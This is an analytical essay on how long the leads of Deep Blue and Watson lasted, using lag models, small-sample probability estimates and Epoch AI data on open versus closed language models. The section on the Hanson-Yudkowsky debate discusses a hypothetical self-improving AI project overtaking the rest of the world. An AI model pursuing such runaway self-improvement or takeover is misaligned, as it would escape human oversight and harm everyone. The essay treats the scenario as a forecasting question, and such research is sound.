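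The day after Watson's victory aired, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) compared Watson with Deep Blue. He recalled that programs such as Deep Fritz had soon matched Deep Blue on desktop PCs, and he asked how long it would be before a computer that could win *Jeopardy!* fitted behind the podium. He gave no number, but the intervals from Deep Blue's history can be applied to Watson. Another program beat a chess champion nine years and seven months after Deep Blue did, and the same interval for Watson would end in August 2020. A laptop program scored highly against grandmasters seven years and five months after Deep Blue's win, which would give June 2018 for Watson.

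Language models had matched Watson's accuracy by September 2023, three years after the first date. The published evidence that a model can do this on a single workstation dates from August 2026, eight years after the second date.

### The task, the criterion and the starting date

A forecaster first has to decide how broadly to define the task in which a system led. A broader definition usually gives a shorter lag, because more systems count as rivals. If Watson's task was *Jeopardy!*, the best-supported lag is twelve years and eight months. If it was any quiz against a champion, the lag falls to four years and nine months, and on the simpler TREC questions Watson may never have been ahead. The definition should be about as broad as the task in the new case. For example, a business that wants to know when it can buy an equally good question-answering system from someone else should use a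 definition that leaves out buzzers and betting.

A forecaster should decide what counts as matching IBM's system before looking at the lags, because the chess results alone give lags from about three years to nearly ten, depending on the criterion. The criterion should also be testable without a sponsor, since a chess program may have to wait years for a match, whereas anyone with a set of old *Jeopardy!* clues can test a program's accuracy. The two strict lags, for a match win over a chess champion and for accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues, therefore measure slightly different things.

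The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. The public victory is the easiest date to find, but DeepQA had reached about 70 percent accuracy in 2010, and counting from then adds as much as a year to Watson's lag. In chess, the count could start in 1988, when Deep Thought beat a grandmaster. If catching up means beating IBM's machine of the time in a single game, the count ends in 1995, when Fritz did so, two years before the victory that made Deep Blue famous.

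A forecaster could also measure the lead from a date later than Deep Blue's 1997 victory. AI Impacts does not treat that win as proof that Deep Blue was the better player, and counts Rybka, in 2006, as the first program above the best humans. By this criterion, IBM may not have been the first to surpass them.

### What IBM's exit does to the lags

IBM stopped competing after each win, so both lags measure how long other teams took to reach a fixed level of performance. They do not show how long IBM would have stayed ahead if it had kept working.

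Suppose the leader is L rating points ahead, its rivals improve by r points a year, and the leader improves by g points a year. Then

time for rivals to reach the old mark = L/r

time for rivals to catch the leader = L/(r − g), if r is greater than g

If a program leads by 400 points and its rivals gain 47 points a year, roughly the pace of the best chess programs after 2006, the rivals reach the leader's original level in eight and a half years. If the leader also gains 20 points a year, they need almost 15 years to catch it, and if it gains 30, they need more than 23. If the leader gains 47 or more, they never catch up.

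If rates of improvement are constant, then, an active leader would have stayed ahead for at least as long as the lag. Hsu's plan for a chip at least 12 times as fast suggests that IBM still had room to improve. But if IBM had stayed, its rivals might have improved faster, because they would have had a machine to play against, a reason to raise money, and more published work to copy. If they had gained 80 points a year as a result while IBM gained 20, they would have caught up in less than seven years, sooner than they reached the fixed mark in the first example.

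IBM's reason for leaving also limits the comparison, because it had little to gain from repeating either win. A company that earns money from being ahead has a strong reason to continue, so a forecaster can't assume that such a company will leave.

### The chance that a lead lasts five years

The simplest method is to count. By the strict criteria, both leads lasted more than five years. Two out of two would give a probability of 100 percent, which nobody should believe on so little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

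probability = (successes + 1)/(cases + 2) = 3/4

Under the easiest criteria that still give each system a lead, neither lead lasted five years, so the same rule gives 25 percent. Changing the criteria therefore lowers the estimate from 75 percent to 25 percent.

Counting ignores how long each lead lasted. A model that uses the lengths can assume that a lead is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted. If the average lag is m years, then

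probability of lasting five years = e^(−5/m)

| Criteria | Lags | Average | Chance of five years | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: match win over a chess champion; Watson's accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues | 9 years 7 months; 12 years 8 months | 11.1 years | 64% | 34–92% |
| Easy: even score among grandmasters; any quiz win over Jennings | 3 years 2 months; 4 years 9 months | 4.0 years | 28% | 5–80% |

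Together, the two intervals cover nearly every possible answer, from 5 to 92 percent, because two observations give very little information about an average. In this model, the 90 percent interval for the true average runs from 0.42 to 5.6 times the observed average, or from 4.7 to 63 years under the strict criteria.

Watson's lag causes another problem because it has not ended. More than 15 years later, nobody has beaten champions in a second televised *Jeopardy!* match. The usual method adds those years to the total without counting an ending. Combined with Deep Blue's lag, this gives one ending in about 25 years, which implies an 82 percent chance that a lag lasts at least five years. That figure is misleading because the method assumes that Watson's lag could have ended at any time, and it could not end while nobody was trying to stage a match.

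Fame distorts the sample as well. Suppose that only 30 percent of all leads last five years, but that those leads are five times as likely as the others to become well known. Among the well-known ones, the share that last five years is

(5 × 0.3)/(5 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 68 percent

There would then be a 46 percent chance that two famous leads both lasted five years, compared with 9 percent for two leads picked at random. Two long leads would be unsurprising even though most leads were short.

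The factor of five is invented, and the effect could be smaller for these two systems because both were famous on the day they won, before anyone knew how long the lead would last. But a machine with a close rival would probably have attracted less attention, so famous systems still tend to be ones with large margins, which usually take longer to close.

The cases are not independent either. IBM chose both tasks, paid for both teams and stopped competing both times. Few other teams were trying to match either machine, which lengthened both lags.

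With only these two cases, a reasonable baseline probability for a five-year lead is somewhere between a quarter and three quarters, and evidence about the new case should count for much more than the baseline. A forecaster could get a better baseline from a list of first achievements compiled without knowing how long each lead lasted.

### The argument over a runaway AI project

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, have argued since 2008 about whether one small project could build an AI that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. When they debated in person in June 2011, four months after Watson's match aired, neither mentioned Watson or Deep Blue.

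Hanson brought up Watson in a blog post four days later. He thought a runaway project was unlikely because it would need a few very powerful insights that nobody else had. In his view, most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and the recent big ones, such as Watson, came from combining many small contributions.

Watson's history supports him on how such systems improve, since no single discovery turned DeepQA into a champion.

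The Watson case gives less support to the idea that many small contributions keep leads short. Rivals had to reproduce those contributions one by one, and Watsonsim, a copy built by students, was still far behind Watson four years after the match. However, Hanson was arguing against the idea of a project that takes over the world within weeks, and a long lead at a quiz is no evidence for such a takeover.

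Yudkowsky (2013) used Deep Blue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to explain what he meant by general intelligence. Deep Blue could steer a chess game toward a win against Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. A human engineer, by contrast, can look at a beehive and a beaver's dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. At most, this comparison shows that Deep Blue's record cannot be used to set a limit on how far a general AI would pull ahead, because Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem, including its own design.

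Yudkowsky also considered what chess shows about the returns to investment in AI. Exponential growth in a program's computing power raises its search depth, and apparently its rating, only linearly. CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, uses computer-chess ratings as an example of sharply diminishing returns. But Yudkowsky added that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than hardware, particularly after programmers began publishing their source code.

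This disagreement is partly about units. Ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of scoring by the same factor. If each doubling of speed adds 52 to 100 points, ten times the speed adds 173 to 332 points and multiplies the odds by 2.7 to 6.8. Returns to speed still diminish when measured in odds, but less than when measured in rating points. For a company trying to keep a lead, improvements in software may matter more, because a rival with better algorithms doesn't need to buy as much hardware.

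In a published written discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess programs' strength over time should look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would jump a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He added that he had no strong opinion and didn't remember anyone being surprised by the trend in chess. Christiano replied by citing the Swedish rating list.

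The list's steady trend supports Christiano's view for commercial programs, but it cannot be used to test Yudkowsky's guess about Deep Blue, because Deep Blue was never on the list. Yudkowsky also objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano answered that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that nobody could name many technologies with the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected.

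Christiano did accept that one team can get far ahead at a game. In the same discussion, he first put AlphaZero about five years ahead of its nearest competition at Go, then revised his best guess to about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the fast progress to how little people had invested in Go programs before. In his view, an innovation usually starts small, and by the time it has large effects, it has become an industry with many people working on improvements.

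On this account, Deep Blue and Watson were innovations, and their long leads are weak evidence about a technology that attracts huge investment. Yudkowsky could accept the same facts and reply that the first general AI will itself be an innovation, and that its effects will come too fast for an industry to form around it. The two systems fit both views, so evidence from a field with many well-funded teams would be more useful.

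### How long today's models stay ahead

Language models are such a field. Epoch AI, a research organization, measures them with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives a model's expected score for a given index value, much as the Elo formula gives a player's expected score for a given difference in ratings.

One way to measure a lead is to compare closed models, which their owners keep on their own computers, with open models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 index points. In October 2025 the figures had been three months and about 7 points. The lag depends heavily on the test:

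| Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's index for cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch's test on assembling IKEA furniture | About 7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The figures for cybersecurity and furniture come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last two rows from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests. Developers can practice on public tests, which may be why the lag on them looks shorter. A short lag can also go with a large gap in performance. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. At that pace, a model seven months behind would trail by about 36 percentage points.

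Figures for single models are rough. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch gives it a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, so Kimi was then nearly 8 points behind the best closed model. But the confidence range for Kimi's score is almost 11 points wide.

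Another measure is how long a model stays in first place. According to Epoch's figures, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

If half of all leads end within seven weeks and the chance of ending never changes, a lead has less than one chance in 100 billion of lasting five years. That estimate isn't credible, because the index covers too few years to contain a five-year lead. GPT-4's year at the top would also have a probability of only about 0.6 percent in this model. Still, the same formula gave 64 percent for the two IBM systems, so the result depends far more on the choice of comparison cases than on the arithmetic.

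The seven-week figure also describes individual models' leads. A company's lead can last much longer, because the model that overtakes its leading model may be its own. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later.

### Why a general gap is a different quantity

The four-month lag, like the lags for Deep Blue and Watson, measures the time until another system reaches a fixed level. But the developers of the leading language models kept improving them, so a follower can match each earlier score within a few months and still never take the lead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on another index the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had reached 60.

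Averaging also hides leads at single tasks. If an index averages 20 tests equally, a team that is 50 points ahead on one test and level on the rest leads by only 2.5 points overall. Deep Blue would have scored close to zero on such an index, because it could take only the chess test. A small overall gap therefore doesn't rule out a large and lasting lead at one task.

The index also changes over time. In July 2026 Epoch AI said it had begun tracking 13 more tests, seven of which feed into the index. A general index needs new tests because models eventually get nearly everything right on the old ones. Beating the world chess champion meant much the same in 2006 as in 1997, so the chess lag is easier to interpret than a gap in index points.

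A general lead could also raise the leader's rate of progress, g in the formula above, because a model that can write software and help with research could speed up its developer's work. The model may also raise the rivals' rate, r, if they can buy access to it or learn from it. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about which effect would be stronger. Deep Blue and Watson offer no evidence on this, because neither could help IBM build the next machine.
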